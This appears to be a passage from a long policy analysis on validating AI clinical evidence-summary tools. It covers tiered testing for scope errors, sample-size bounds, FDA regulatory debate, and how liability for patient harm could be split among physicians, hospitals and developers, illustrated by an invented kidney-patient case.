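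The AMA was more demanding about the AI that insurers use to refuse payment. It wants laws requiring insurers to disclose the clinical logic, sources and version history behind a refusal. It also wants audits at least once a year and after any material change to the model. A doctor treating the kidney patient would benefit from the same information about her own tool, especially its version history. The AMA has an interest here too, since MedCity lists it and its journal *JAMA* among OpenEvidence's content partners.

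### Whether automated grades match human ones

Only software could grade the evidence behind every answer. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) cites an estimate of 30 to 60 minutes to assess the quality of one study. At that rate, a person would need 16.5 to 33 hours to assess the 33 references in an average OpenEvidence answer.

Neither OpenEvidence's launch announcement nor Fierce Healthcare's report gives figures on how often EvidenceGrade agrees with trained human graders. In *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?*, iatroX proposes testing this by having independent GRADE-trained reviewers grade the same questions.

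Tests of language models on related tasks have had mixed results. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement* cites a 2024 study in which models and humans agreed on a study's overall risk of bias 61% of the time. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) used a checklist for how well researchers report observational studies, and found 85% overall agreement among models, human reviewers and the studies' own authors. The models matched the human reviewers completely on standard formatting but less well on complex questions of method. This suggests that models may grade evidence poorly, because grading depends mostly on questions of method, although neither test covered full GRADE ratings.

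Some projects keep people involved for this reason. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system for writing guidelines in which two AI agents separately rate the certainty of the evidence and experts decide when the agents disagree. This catches only errors that the agents don't share. The international group that maintains GRADE is also building an official tool, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tool applies explicit decision rules that GRADE experts have validated, and that it will support human raters. The group is still evaluating the first version and has not formally approved it.

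Human graders also disagree with one another, so it would be unfair to expect perfect agreement from software. A useful study would have several trained people grade the same answers independently and compare the software's disagreements with theirs. It would also need questions about patients whom the trials excluded, because a grader that ignored indirectness could agree with humans on most ordinary questions and still wrongly give an A in the kidney patient's case.

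## What validation should be required before adoption

Validation is testing that shows whether a tool performs well enough for its stated use, users and patients. The FDA doesn't require it for a summary tool that falls outside the definition of a medical device, so a hospital that wants evidence before connecting such a tool to its records has to get it from the developer or test the tool itself. The published comparisons of clinical tools are not enough, because they don't score scope errors separately.

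### Six levels of testing

Validation can start with the documents a tool finds and work up to what happens to patients.

| Level | Question | Failures it detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Did the tool find the right studies? | A missed trial, an outdated guideline, a retracted article |
| 2. Support | Does each sentence match its source? | Wrong numbers, invented or misattributed claims |
| 3. Scope | Does each claim stay within the source's limits? | Wider populations, longer periods or more certainty than the evidence supports |
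| 4. Omission | Does the answer leave out anything that could change the decision? | A missing harm, a trial with the opposite result |
| 5. Decision | Do clinicians decide better with the tool? | Bad answers that they follow, good ones that they ignore |
| 6. Outcome | Do patients fare better? | Harms and benefits that the other tests did not predict |

At the first level, a librarian who hasn't seen the tool's answer lists the studies that a good answer needs, and testers count how many the tool found. At the second level, a reviewer compares each sentence of the answer with the passage it cites. The third level takes longer because the reviewer needs the full study report, including the eligibility criteria. At the fourth level, experts should write down what a safe answer must mention before they read the tool's version, since a fluent answer can seem complete even when it omits important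 facts.

A summary can pass one level and fail the next. The invented heart drug trial excluded people with severe kidney disease. If a tool finds the trial and reports its heart attack rates correctly but describes the patients as "adults with heart disease", its summary passes the first two levels and fails the third. A summary that states the exclusion passes the third level, but it fails the fourth if it doesn't mention that the drug doubled the rate of dangerous rises in potassium.

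The lower levels of validation are still necessary when results at the fifth level are good. In the dermatology experiment with the retrieval tool CORA, physicians became more accurate on average but sometimes followed bad answers. Only checking the text can show what was wrong with those answers.

The sixth level is the most informative and the hardest to reach. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients have a serious drug reaction, and a good summary tool would reduce that to 1.5%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 10,800 patients in each group, and more if researchers randomise clinicians instead of patients. An October 2025 report from a *JAMA* summit on AI, whose abstract is reprinted in Medical Brief's *Potential of medical liability pitfalls with increasing AI use*, explains that tools' health effects often go unmeasured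 because evaluation is extremely challenging or not required. Derek Angus, the report's first author, said of the summit's discussions that the "tools that are most adopted have been least evaluated".

If hospitals had to wait for outcome trials, they would have almost no summary tools to choose from and could miss some that help patients. A more workable rule would require the first four levels before adoption, and the fifth before a tool reads patients' records or recommends treatment for a particular patient. The sixth could follow during the rollout. A hospital group introducing a tool gradually can choose at random which sites get it first, then compare patients' outcomes there with those at the sites still waiting.

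### A test for scope errors

To test for scope errors, testers should first choose trials, reviews and guidelines with limits that matter to treatment, such as an excluded group, a single dose or a short follow-up, and record the passage that states each limit. Some of the limits should appear only in a table or supplement, because a tool that reads only abstracts will miss those. Testers should then write several questions for each source, covering patients just inside and just outside the limit.

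Suppose the heart drug trial excluded anyone with an eGFR, the usual measure of kidney function, below 30.

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| Do these drugs prevent heart attacks? | Gives the benefit and the harm, and states that the trial excluded people with an eGFR below 30 |
| Should a 70-year-old with an eGFR of 32 take the drug? | Applies the trial's findings and advises checking his potassium |
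| Should a 70-year-old with an eGFR of 28 take the drug? | States that the trial excluded patients like him, and presents any advice as an inference |

The two patients are so similar that a doctor might reasonably treat them alike. The tool shouldn't lose marks for suggesting that the benefit may carry over to the second patient, as long as it includes a warning that the trial's evidence doesn't cover him. A tool that attached the same warning to every answer would do well on the second patient but badly on the first, so the pair also tests for excessive caution. The test should also include patients far outside the limit, such as someone on dialysis, because errors about them are more dangerous.

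Two reviewers then judge each answer independently, using the full source and the recorded limit. They should not know which system wrote the answer, so all the answers need the same format. Some answers should come from people, such as clinicians or librarians, who had 20 minutes with the same question. The testers can also plant scope errors in a few correct answers to see how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 80%, the true error rate is probably about a quarter higher than the rate they report.

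The percentage of summaries on which reviewers agree can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers read 200 summaries. Both find an error in 12, both find none in 176, and each flags six that the other passes. They agree on 94% of the summaries, but on only half of the 24 that at least one reviewer flagged. Each flags 9%, so they would agree on 0.09² + 0.91² = 83.6% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.94 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836) = 0.63. That is reasonable agreement, and much better than the 0.10 to 0.20 in the NYU Langone study. A third reviewer can settle the 12 disagreements.

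Reviewers also need to grade severity, because many overgeneralisations are harmless. A simple scale would have three grades:

- minor, if the wording is too broad but no treatment would change;
- moderate, if the treatment could change but serious harm is unlikely;
- serious, if a clinician who followed the answer would probably give or withhold a treatment to the patient's serious detriment.

Comparing the tool's summaries with human ones shows how demanding the standard is. If specialists with 20 minutes make serious scope errors in 5% of their summaries, rejecting a tool that makes them in 2% would be odd. But the comparison can't replace an absolute limit, because a popular tool writes far more summaries than any specialist does. The comparison is also expensive, because at an error rate of 5%, testers need about 650 summaries from people and 650 from the tool to show, with 80% power,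 that the tool is no more than three percentage points worse.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the tool makes no serious errors in n independent cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

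If testers check 300 cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, they need 3,000 cases without an error. Each error they find increases the number of cases they need.

| Serious errors found | Cases needed for a bound of 1% | Cases needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
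| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

Whether a 1% rate of serious errors is good enough depends on how often clinicians ask questions whose answers rest on a limit in the source. If they ask 10,000 questions a month and 500 are of this kind, a 1% rate means five serious errors a month, and a 0.1% rate means one every two months. Most of those errors may do no harm, because the clinician notices the mistake or decides against the treatment for another reason.

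A small test is also likely to fail a good tool. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 300 cases. If the testers use 775 cases and allow up to three errors, its chance of passing rises to 46%, with the same protection against a tool that is over the limit. A developer confident in its product should therefore prefer a bigger test.

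The bound applies only to the mix of patients in the test. If 30 of the 300 cases concern kidney disease and the tool gets all of them right, the bound for kidney patients is about 10%. Claiming a 1% bound for each of five groups (people with kidney disease, people with liver disease, pregnant women, children and the very old) requires 300 cases per group, or 1,500 in all.

The cases must also be independent. If testers write ten questions about each of 30 trials, a tool that misreads one trial may get all ten questions about it wrong. In the worst case, the testers have 30 independent cases, not 300, and the bound is 10% again. The safest approach is to count each source as one case, and to count that case as an error if the tool gets any of its questions wrong. The variants in the NOHARM benchmark raise the same problem.

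### Why an update can void the result

A test result applies only to the system tested, which includes the language model, the document collection, the search method and the developer's instructions to the model. If the developer replaces the model, a hospital can infer little about the new system from the old one's 300 clean answers and the 1% bound. Newer models are not always better. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, ChatGPT-4o generalised more often than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

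The developer may not have chosen the update, because many tools run on another company's model. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, asks how device makers can detect and respond to such changes. Covington gives contracts and technical controls as examples. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, advises developers to negotiate advance notice of changes and the right to stay on a fixed version of the model. Innolitics has also proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch changes that the supplier didn't announce.

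Human reviewers can't work at that pace. If two reviewers spend 15 minutes each on an answer, 300 answers take 150 hours. An AI judge could read all of them, and people could check every answer it flags and a random sample of the rest. According to Innolitics, the FDA would expect an AI judge to meet the same standards of independence from the developer as a human judge. That seems wise, since Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The questions should stay secret, with some new ones in each round, so developers can't tune their tools to them and models can't learn them in training.

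Testing on prepared questions should continue alongside checks of real answers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the FDA paper's monitoring methods as periodic benchmarking, clinicians' review of samples and checks for declining performance. The earlier formula gives a rough sample size. If an update raised the serious error rate to 2%, reviewers would have to read about 3/0.02 = 150 relevant answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious error.

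Error reports from clinicians can reveal problems that no tester thought of, but they can't show how common an error is, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. A useful report includes the question, the full answer, the sources, the tool's version and what happened to the patient. The developer and the hospital should agree beforehand on what they will do after a confirmed serious error, such as retest the tool on similar sources or warn other hospitals. The FDA's September 2025 request for comments on monitoring AI devices asked about "triggers for reassessment", according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

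### What the current rules and guidance ask

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. They advise hospitals to set up AI governance, ask vendors how they tested a product, monitor it in proportion to its risk and report safety events confidentially. These are sensible steps, and the confidential reports could become a valuable record of scope errors. But the guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of test cases, so a hospital could follow all of it and still accept a vendor's exam scores as proof of testing.

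The American Medical Association's toolkit for health systems, also from 2025, has eight steps, including vendor evaluation and oversight. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* reports that a health system's policy should at least describe permitted and prohibited uses of AI, set retention periods for certain information and require training for everyone who uses it. The retention periods could help with validation if they cover saved answers, because reviewers could then check those answers later. Fierce Healthcare adds that relatively few organisations have well-developed AI governance.

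Federal rules for health record software are binding but narrower. Since January 2025, developers of certified record systems have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive decision tool they supply with those systems. These include the tool's intended use, warnings about out-of-scope uses, the results of outside validation, and how often the developer updates it. The rules don't set a minimum standard for performance, and they probably don't cover a summary tool that a hospital connects separately or a doctor opens on her phone. But a hospital whose record system came with a summary tool could use the information to see whether anyone had validated it on patients like its own.

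In December 2025 the federal health department, HHS, proposed removing these transparency requirements as part of wider deregulation. They remain in force until a final rule removes them. Hospitals would then have to get the same information through contracts, which is probably easier for large systems than for small ones.

CHART, a reporting standard published in August 2025, covers studies of chatbots that summarise clinical evidence or give health advice. Researchers following its 12 items describe, among other things, the model and version, the prompts, and how they judged the answers. CHART is voluntary unless a journal requires it, and it sets no minimum performance, so a developer could comply fully while reporting poor results or a test that did not assess scope. A hospital could still reasonably ask for test results in this form, because it would then know which version the developer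 tested and on what questions.

None of these documents requires anyone to compare a summary's claims with the limits of its sources. They mainly call for processes and disclosure, which help a hospital only if someone has made that comparison.

### The debate over the FDA's framework

The FDA's discussion paper could lead to more specific requirements, but only for tools that count as devices. The paper is not draft guidance, and the FDA states that it doesn't propose policy or address whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out its ideas. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 of them. Covington warns that formal policy may be months or years away.

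The paper sorts a tool's functions by how far each one directs or takes action, from offering information to acting without supervision, and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics notes that the FDA would judge how directive a function is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. A summary tool that recommends the heart drug for a particular patient would probably rate higher on both measures than one that lists studies of the drug.

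The FDA would expect more evidence for higher-risk functions. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) compares the agency's "competency-based approach" to the way doctors qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests and then evaluation in clinical settings. Innolitics lists ten areas for the benchmarks, several of which are relevant to scope errors, such as knowledge of contraindications and special populations, performance in subgroups, false confidence, and consistency when a question is rephrased. None specifically tests whether an answer stays within its cited sources, so a scope test would be a useful addition.

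The clinical tests range from running the device on past cases to a prospective study, which the FDA wouldn't require for every device. The agency would evaluate the finished product as users receive it, not just the language model. That matters for summary tools because their errors depend partly on what the developer gives the model access to.

The FDA also asks what standard a device should meet. Axios quotes two possibilities: a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care and "a median clinician in practice". Neither works well for scope errors on its own, because a panel that doesn't know about the kidney exclusion could approve the misleading summary, and the median clinician might have missed the exclusion too. It would be better for reviewers to check the summary against the trial report and compare it with a summary written by the median clinician.

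The most disputed question is whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for closer monitoring after sale. Innolitics supports the trade, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures nobody could predict. It also sells this kind of work. Its point about versions is right for summary tools, but the trade puts more risk on the first patients, so it is fair only if somebody actually does the monitoring. Lenz writes that the FDA has in practice been reluctant to make this trade with other devices, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

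Device makers are wary of monitoring requirements. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, their largest trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current evaluation methods and avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. MedTech Dive reports that another industry group, responding to the FDA's 2025 request, suggested that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may not need monitoring after sale. That argument is weaker for a summary tool because, even if its model is locked, new articles enter its collection all the time and developers often replace the model.

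AdvaMed reasonably objects to uniform burdens, since a tool that finds articles needs less oversight than one that recommends doses. It also wants wider use of predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer and the FDA agree in advance which changes the manufacturer may make and how it will test them. For a summary tool, such a plan could require the developer to pass the scope test again before releasing each new model. This would address the main concern about updates without requiring a new application for each one.

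Hospitals generally want developers to do the monitoring. Bettelheim reports that they argue many systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to identify from outside. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups likewise told the FDA in October that the tools' makers are best equipped to evaluate them. In its comments on the 2025 request, the American Hospital Association suggested that manufacturers submit detailed monitoring plans when they seek clearance, 24x7 reports. The association thought this could streamline clearance while keeping patients safe.

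The hospitals are largely right about testing, because only the developer can see the answers from every site and compare versions. But a developer usually can't see whether the kidney patient's potassium rose after his doctor read the summary, so monitoring that leaves out hospitals would miss the harm that matters most. The FDA's advisers were also divided in November 2024. According to RAPS, some argued that responsibility may lie with manufacturers or health systems and not with the agency, and one thought local governance was probably more important than national rules.

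The American Medical Association (AMA) responded to the paper in October by calling for "risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible medical device innovation". AdvaMed and the hospitals also favour risk-based rules, but the parties disagree about which products are risky enough to need monitoring and who should pay for it. In November, the AMA made a more specific request for laws requiring AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Such laws could cover summary tools that the FDA doesn't regulate.

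### What each party could reasonably do

Developers are best placed to run the full scope test because they control the system and can spread the cost over all their customers. They could publish the results for each version, broken down by patient group and severity, and have outsiders choose the questions and judge the answers. They could also number their versions, store each answer with the passages retrieved for it, and tell hospitals before changing the model. Publishing error rates can help competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers, but a company that knows its error rate and keeps it secret may look worse in court.

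A hospital can't fully validate every tool itself, but it can ask for validation results and refuse a product that has none. It should also run a short local check with questions from its own clinicians, including some about patients whom trials often exclude. If the check finds no serious errors in 60 cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for the serious error rate is still about 5%. The check can therefore rule out a very bad tool but can't establish that a tool is safe. It is more useful for finding local problems, such as advice that conflicts with the hospital's guidelines or a link to the patient record that retrieves an outdated kidney test result. After adoption, the hospital can review samples of the tool's summaries and give clinicians an easy way to report errors.

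The FDA could make a scope test part of its review of tools that count as devices, and require another test after major updates. It can't demand a test in advance for exempt tools, but HHS could keep the transparency rules for record systems and extend them to summary tools that hospitals connect separately. The government could also pay for a public set of sources with known limits, and for a hidden set that only independent testers use.

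### Shared testing for small hospitals

A rural hospital with two pharmacists and no research staff can't review 3,000 summaries. With two reviewers each spending 15 minutes per summary, the work would take 1,500 hours. If every hospital had to do this before adopting a tool, small hospitals would either go without or ignore the rule, and their doctors would use free accounts anyway. But hospitals can share one review. Split among 500 health systems, about the number that OpenEvidence lists as partners, the work comes to three hours each.

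Several groups have proposed ways to share the work of validation. Researchers and officials connected with the Coalition for Health AI called in *JAMA* in 2024 for a national network of "assurance laboratories" that would test health AI for everyone. Such labs are one of the five subjects of AdvaMed's 2025 policy roadmap, according to Arnett's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation*. The *JAMA* summit report proposed a nationally representative data infrastructure for learning how tools affect health in different settings. Innolitics sees signs in the FDA's paper that the agency is interested in common benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products on the same questions.

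Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, argues that shared surveillance will work only if companies and hospitals have reasons to take part and the costs stay low. The institute would focus surveillance on unpredictable devices that could seriously harm patients. Summary tools fit that description when they recommend treatments. Hospitals could give companies a reason to take part by agreeing to buy only tools that have undergone the shared test.

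The main objection to assurance labs is about who would run them. Republican members of Congress complained in 2024 that large technology companies and hospital systems could use the labs to hold back smaller competitors. That risk is real, and a lab that depends on developers' fees may also hesitate to fail their products. Public funding, published methods and a choice of several labs would reduce both problems.

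Shared testing works best for the first four levels, because the text of an answer to a general question doesn't depend much on which American hospital asks it. It works less well once a tool reads patients' records, since hospitals store laboratory results and diagnoses in different ways. A tool could pass the shared test on the heart drug and still recommend it to the kidney patient because it failed to find his latest eGFR. The small hospital would have to check for itself that the tool reads its records correctly, perhaps with a few dozen invented patients for whom the lab supplies the correct answers.

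## How responsibility could be divided

Even a tool that passes a good test will mislead some doctors, and some of their patients will be hurt. Under the present rules, who pays depends mostly on who was careless, so an injured patient may get no compensation if nobody was. The American Medical Association (AMA) proposed a different division of responsibility in autumn 2026, and legal scholars have suggested several others.

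### Principles that conflict

Five principles come up most often in arguments about who should pay for an accident:

- control: whoever caused the error should pay for it;
- knowledge: whoever knew of the risk, or could most easily have learned of it, should pay;
- prevention: whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply should pay;
- ability to pay: the cost should fall on somebody with enough money or insurance;
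- fairness to the patient: the person who was hurt, and had no say, should not bear the loss.

In the kidney patient's case, control would make the developer responsible, because its tool left out the trial's exclusion. Knowledge would make all three parties responsible, because the developer can find out how often its tool drops exclusions, but only the doctor and the hospital know that this man's kidneys are failing. Ability to pay might make the hospital responsible even if it did nothing wrong, because it probably has more insurance than the doctor or a young software company. Fairness to the patient means that somebody should compensate him even if all three were careful.

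The prevention principle is the easiest to quantify. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues for placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent it at the lowest cost. Suppose doctors read 100,000 of the tool's treatment answers a year, and exclusions omitted from those answers cause one injury a year, at a cost of $2 million. The developer could prevent the injury for $200,000 a year by making the system retrieve every trial's eligibility criteria. Doctors could prevent it by spending five minutes checking each answer, which would take 8,333 hours a year and cost $1.25 million at $150 an hour. Both precautions cost less than the injury, but the developer's is much cheaper, so the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. If the tool already states the exclusion beside its recommendation, the doctor becomes the cheapest cost avoider,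 because she only has to read it.

The developer doesn't need to bear the whole loss to have a reason to act. If it pays a share s of the damages, and a fraction q of injured patients win compensation, the precaution saves it money when

s × q × $2,000,000 > $200,000.

For fixing the tool to save the developer money, its share of the liability has to exceed 10% if every patient is compensated, or 50% if only one in five is. The fraction compensated may be far lower. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined hospital care in New York in 1984, found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. At 2%, the developer would expect to pay $40,000 a year even if it bore all the liability, so it would save money by leaving the tool as it was. It might still fix the tool to protect its reputation, but liability alone looks like a weak substitute for required testing.

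### The AMA's proposal

In its 2025 comments on the federal government's AI plans, the AMA wrote that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI, and it supported limiting physicians' liability for AI's errors. According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the AMA published a fuller framework on 29 October 2026 that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's reasoning that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from a tool when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

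*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the AMA would assign accountability to the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce harm. This does not by itself ensure that the responsible party can pay.

The policy that AMA delegates adopted in November is more specific. Bettelheim reports three main demands:

- Federal and state laws should protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
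- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

The AMA's case is strongest for tools that read patients' records. Its examples include a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may be unable to verify. Such a tool could have marked the drug as suitable for the kidney patient because it had retrieved a normal kidney test from two years earlier. If the hospital required the doctor to use that tool, the hospital chose both the product and its connection to the records.

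The case for a shield is weaker when a doctor opens a free account on her phone, since she chose the tool herself and knew better than anyone what she was using it for. A shield for all intended use would protect her too.

### Objections to a shield for physicians

A liability shield for doctors who use a tool "as intended" depends on how that phrase is defined. If the tool's terms tell doctors to verify every answer, a doctor who didn't open the trial report has not used it as intended and isn't protected. A developer could write its terms to produce that result. If quick reading counts as intended use, the shield protects her but also removes a legal reason to check. Legislators could define intended use by what the product's design and advertising lead competent doctors to do with it, rather than leave the definition to the developer.

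Losing that legal reason to check may matter less than critics fear. Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in a 2020 *JAMA* paper, and most of the studies found no significant link between a higher risk of malpractice liability and better care. Checking also misses many scope errors, however much a doctor fears a lawsuit. But this argument doesn't hold for limits stated plainly in the tool. Reading those takes little effort and is effective, so a shield should leave doctors liable for ignoring them.

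A more serious objection is that the patient may be left with nobody to sue. Suppose his losses come to $4 million and the doctor's insurance pays up to $1 million per claim, a common limit in the United States. A shield removes that $1 million. It could also remove the hospital's liability for her actions, because that liability normally depends on the employee having committed a wrong. If the statute declares that she was not negligent, the hospital may not be liable for her actions either. If it only bars patients from collecting from her personally, the hospital could still be liable. A bill would have to specify which rule applies.

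The AMA proposes making developers responsible and requiring them to carry insurance. Both parts are necessary because liability insurance normally pays only if the developer is legally liable, and the developer may not be liable if a summary doesn't count as a product. If a legislature passed the shield and the insurance requirement but didn't change the developer's liability, the kidney patient could be worse off than before.

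Regulation can also protect a developer from liability. *Who Is Accountable When Clinical AI Causes Patient Harm*, a blog post by the technology company SoftwareSeni, warns that federal law can block product liability claims against makers of FDA-regulated tools. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), that protection is strongest for devices with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. A summary tool that is not regulated as a medical device does not have this defence.

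The AMA has a stake in how responsibility is divided. It opposed the 2022 proposal that became the federal duty of physicians and hospitals to look for discriminatory decision tools. It also wants physicians to keep control of AI. Under its policy, clinical tools must be "used at the direction of the treating physician", according to Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Critics could fairly ask why the person directing a tool should not answer for it. One reason is that a doctor can decide whether and how to use a tool without controlling what is inside it, just as a surgeon chooses an instrument but is not normally to blame for a hidden crack in the steel.

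Hospitals have their own reasons to resist taking on liability. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference that health systems and the leading AI companies were in a "standoff" over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Agents act with some independence, which summary tools mostly don't yet do. Anderson added that in most states the provider remains liable when it uses any AI tool. Moving liability from doctors to hospitals would change little for the companies that build the tools.

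### How contracts and insurance move the cost

After a court decides who owes the patient money, contracts often determine who bears the cost. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. Suppose a court awards the kidney patient $4 million, of which the hospital owes $1 million and the developer $3 million. If the hospital has indemnified the developer, it must reimburse the $3 million and so pays everything. If the developer has indemnified the hospital, the developer pays everything. The patient receives the same amount either way, if whoever owes it can pay.

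A liability cap limits what one party to a contract can recover from the other. Software companies often set it at a year's fees. A hospital that pays $200,000 a year for a tool could then recover at most $200,000 of a $4 million loss from the developer. Under the same cap, a hospital that got the tool for free could recover nothing. SoftwareSeni reports that indemnities, caps and warranty disclaimers often shift the risk back to the healthcare organisation, whatever the underlying law. The company is a weak source, but such terms do have this effect.

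The AMA's opposition to indemnities matters because a law that made developers responsible would achieve little if they could use contracts to pass the cost back to hospitals and doctors. A large hospital group that negotiates its contract may reasonably prefer to take the risk in return for a lower price, but a rural clinic or a doctor clicking "accept" has no such choice. Many American states already void clauses that make a construction subcontractor pay for the builder's own negligence. A similar law for clinical AI could void clauses that make hospitals or doctors pay for the developer's errors and leave the rest of the contract in force.

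Malpractice insurance spreads the cost further. A doctor's premium depends largely on her specialty and location, so other doctors pay for much of any one claim. She still has a personal reason to avoid claims, because insurers must report payments made on her behalf to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals consult before they grant privileges. The register does not cover payments by developers. Liability policies commonly exclude liability the policyholder took on by contract, so a hospital that signed an indemnity may have to pay from its own funds.

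Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including errors-and-omissions cover, which software companies buy against claims that their work was faulty. Neither is aimed mainly at doctors' malpractice policies, but a malpractice insurer that adopted similar wording could argue that the kidney patient's injury arose from generative AI even though a human wrote the prescription. Doctors and hospitals would do well to ask their insurers about such exclusions before a claim arises.

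Exclusions also make the AMA's insurance requirement harder to meet, because developers can buy only the cover that insurers sell. There is some evidence that insurers will sell it. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, and Anderson takes this as a possible sign that technology companies are starting to accept shared liability. But renewing prescriptions is a much narrower task than answering any medical question, so its risks are easier for an insurer to price.

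### Bills in Congress and the states

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 take opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers immunity from civil claims over their AI's errors when a learned professional, such as a doctor, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, developers would have to publish technical documentation and describe the system's known limits. The immunity would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people bring federal claims against developers for defective design or inadequate warnings.

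The RISE Act would handle scope errors poorly. A developer could disclose that its summaries "may omit exclusion criteria" and be immune from liability when a summary omitted them, even though the kidney patient's doctor would have learned nothing from that disclosure about the trial she was reading about. The bill rewards disclosure but sets no minimum standard of performance. The AI LEAD Act would help the patient more by establishing that the tool is a product, but he would still have to prove that it was defective.

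Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A hospital and a developer can still dispute causation or blame each other. Utah was considering some form of shared liability in October 2026, according to Anderson.

### Four arrangements for one injury

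Four different failures could have led to the kidney patient's injury:

- The trial report stated the exclusion, and the tool dropped it.
- The trial report itself left out the exclusion, and the tool summarised it faithfully.
- The tool used to state the exclusion, but the hospital installed an update without testing it, and the new version didn't.
- The tool stated the exclusion beside its recommendation, and the doctor ignored it.

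A safe harbour tied to validation is an alternative to the present fault rules for assigning the cost. In 2016 the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed that an agency certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would face only negligence claims, while makers of uncertified ones would be strictly liable. A version more generous to makers would protect the developer of a tested summary tool from all claims unless the developer had concealed a known failure.

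Under enterprise liability, an organisation is liable for harm caused by its activity as a whole, so the patient doesn't have to identify the individual at fault. Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler argued in 1994 for placing malpractice liability on hospitals instead of individual doctors. David Vladeck suggested in 2014 that the companies behind a driverless car could share liability as a "common enterprise" when nobody can explain a crash. For summary tools, the hospital and the developer could be jointly liable for any injury caused by a misleading answer.

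A no-fault fund pays injured patients without requiring proof that anyone was careless. New Zealand has such a scheme for injuries from medical treatment, and patients there generally can't sue for compensation. The United States has a narrower one for vaccines, which it funds with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett argued in 2021 that AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation in health care, partly because fault is hard to trace.

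The table shows who would pay the patient first, assuming the generous safe harbour, joint liability without proof of fault, and a fund limited to injuries from misleading AI answers.

| What went wrong | Present fault rules | Safe harbour | Enterprise liability | No-fault fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool dropped the exclusion | Doctor or developer, if careless | Possibly nobody, if the version passed its test | Hospital and developer | Fund |
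| The trial report was wrong | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | Hospital and developer | Fund |
| The hospital installed an untested update | Hospital, perhaps with the developer | Hospital and developer, with no protection | Hospital and developer | Fund |
| The doctor ignored the stated limit | Doctor, and the hospital if it employs her | The same | Hospital, if it also answers for its doctors | The fund doesn't apply, so the doctor |

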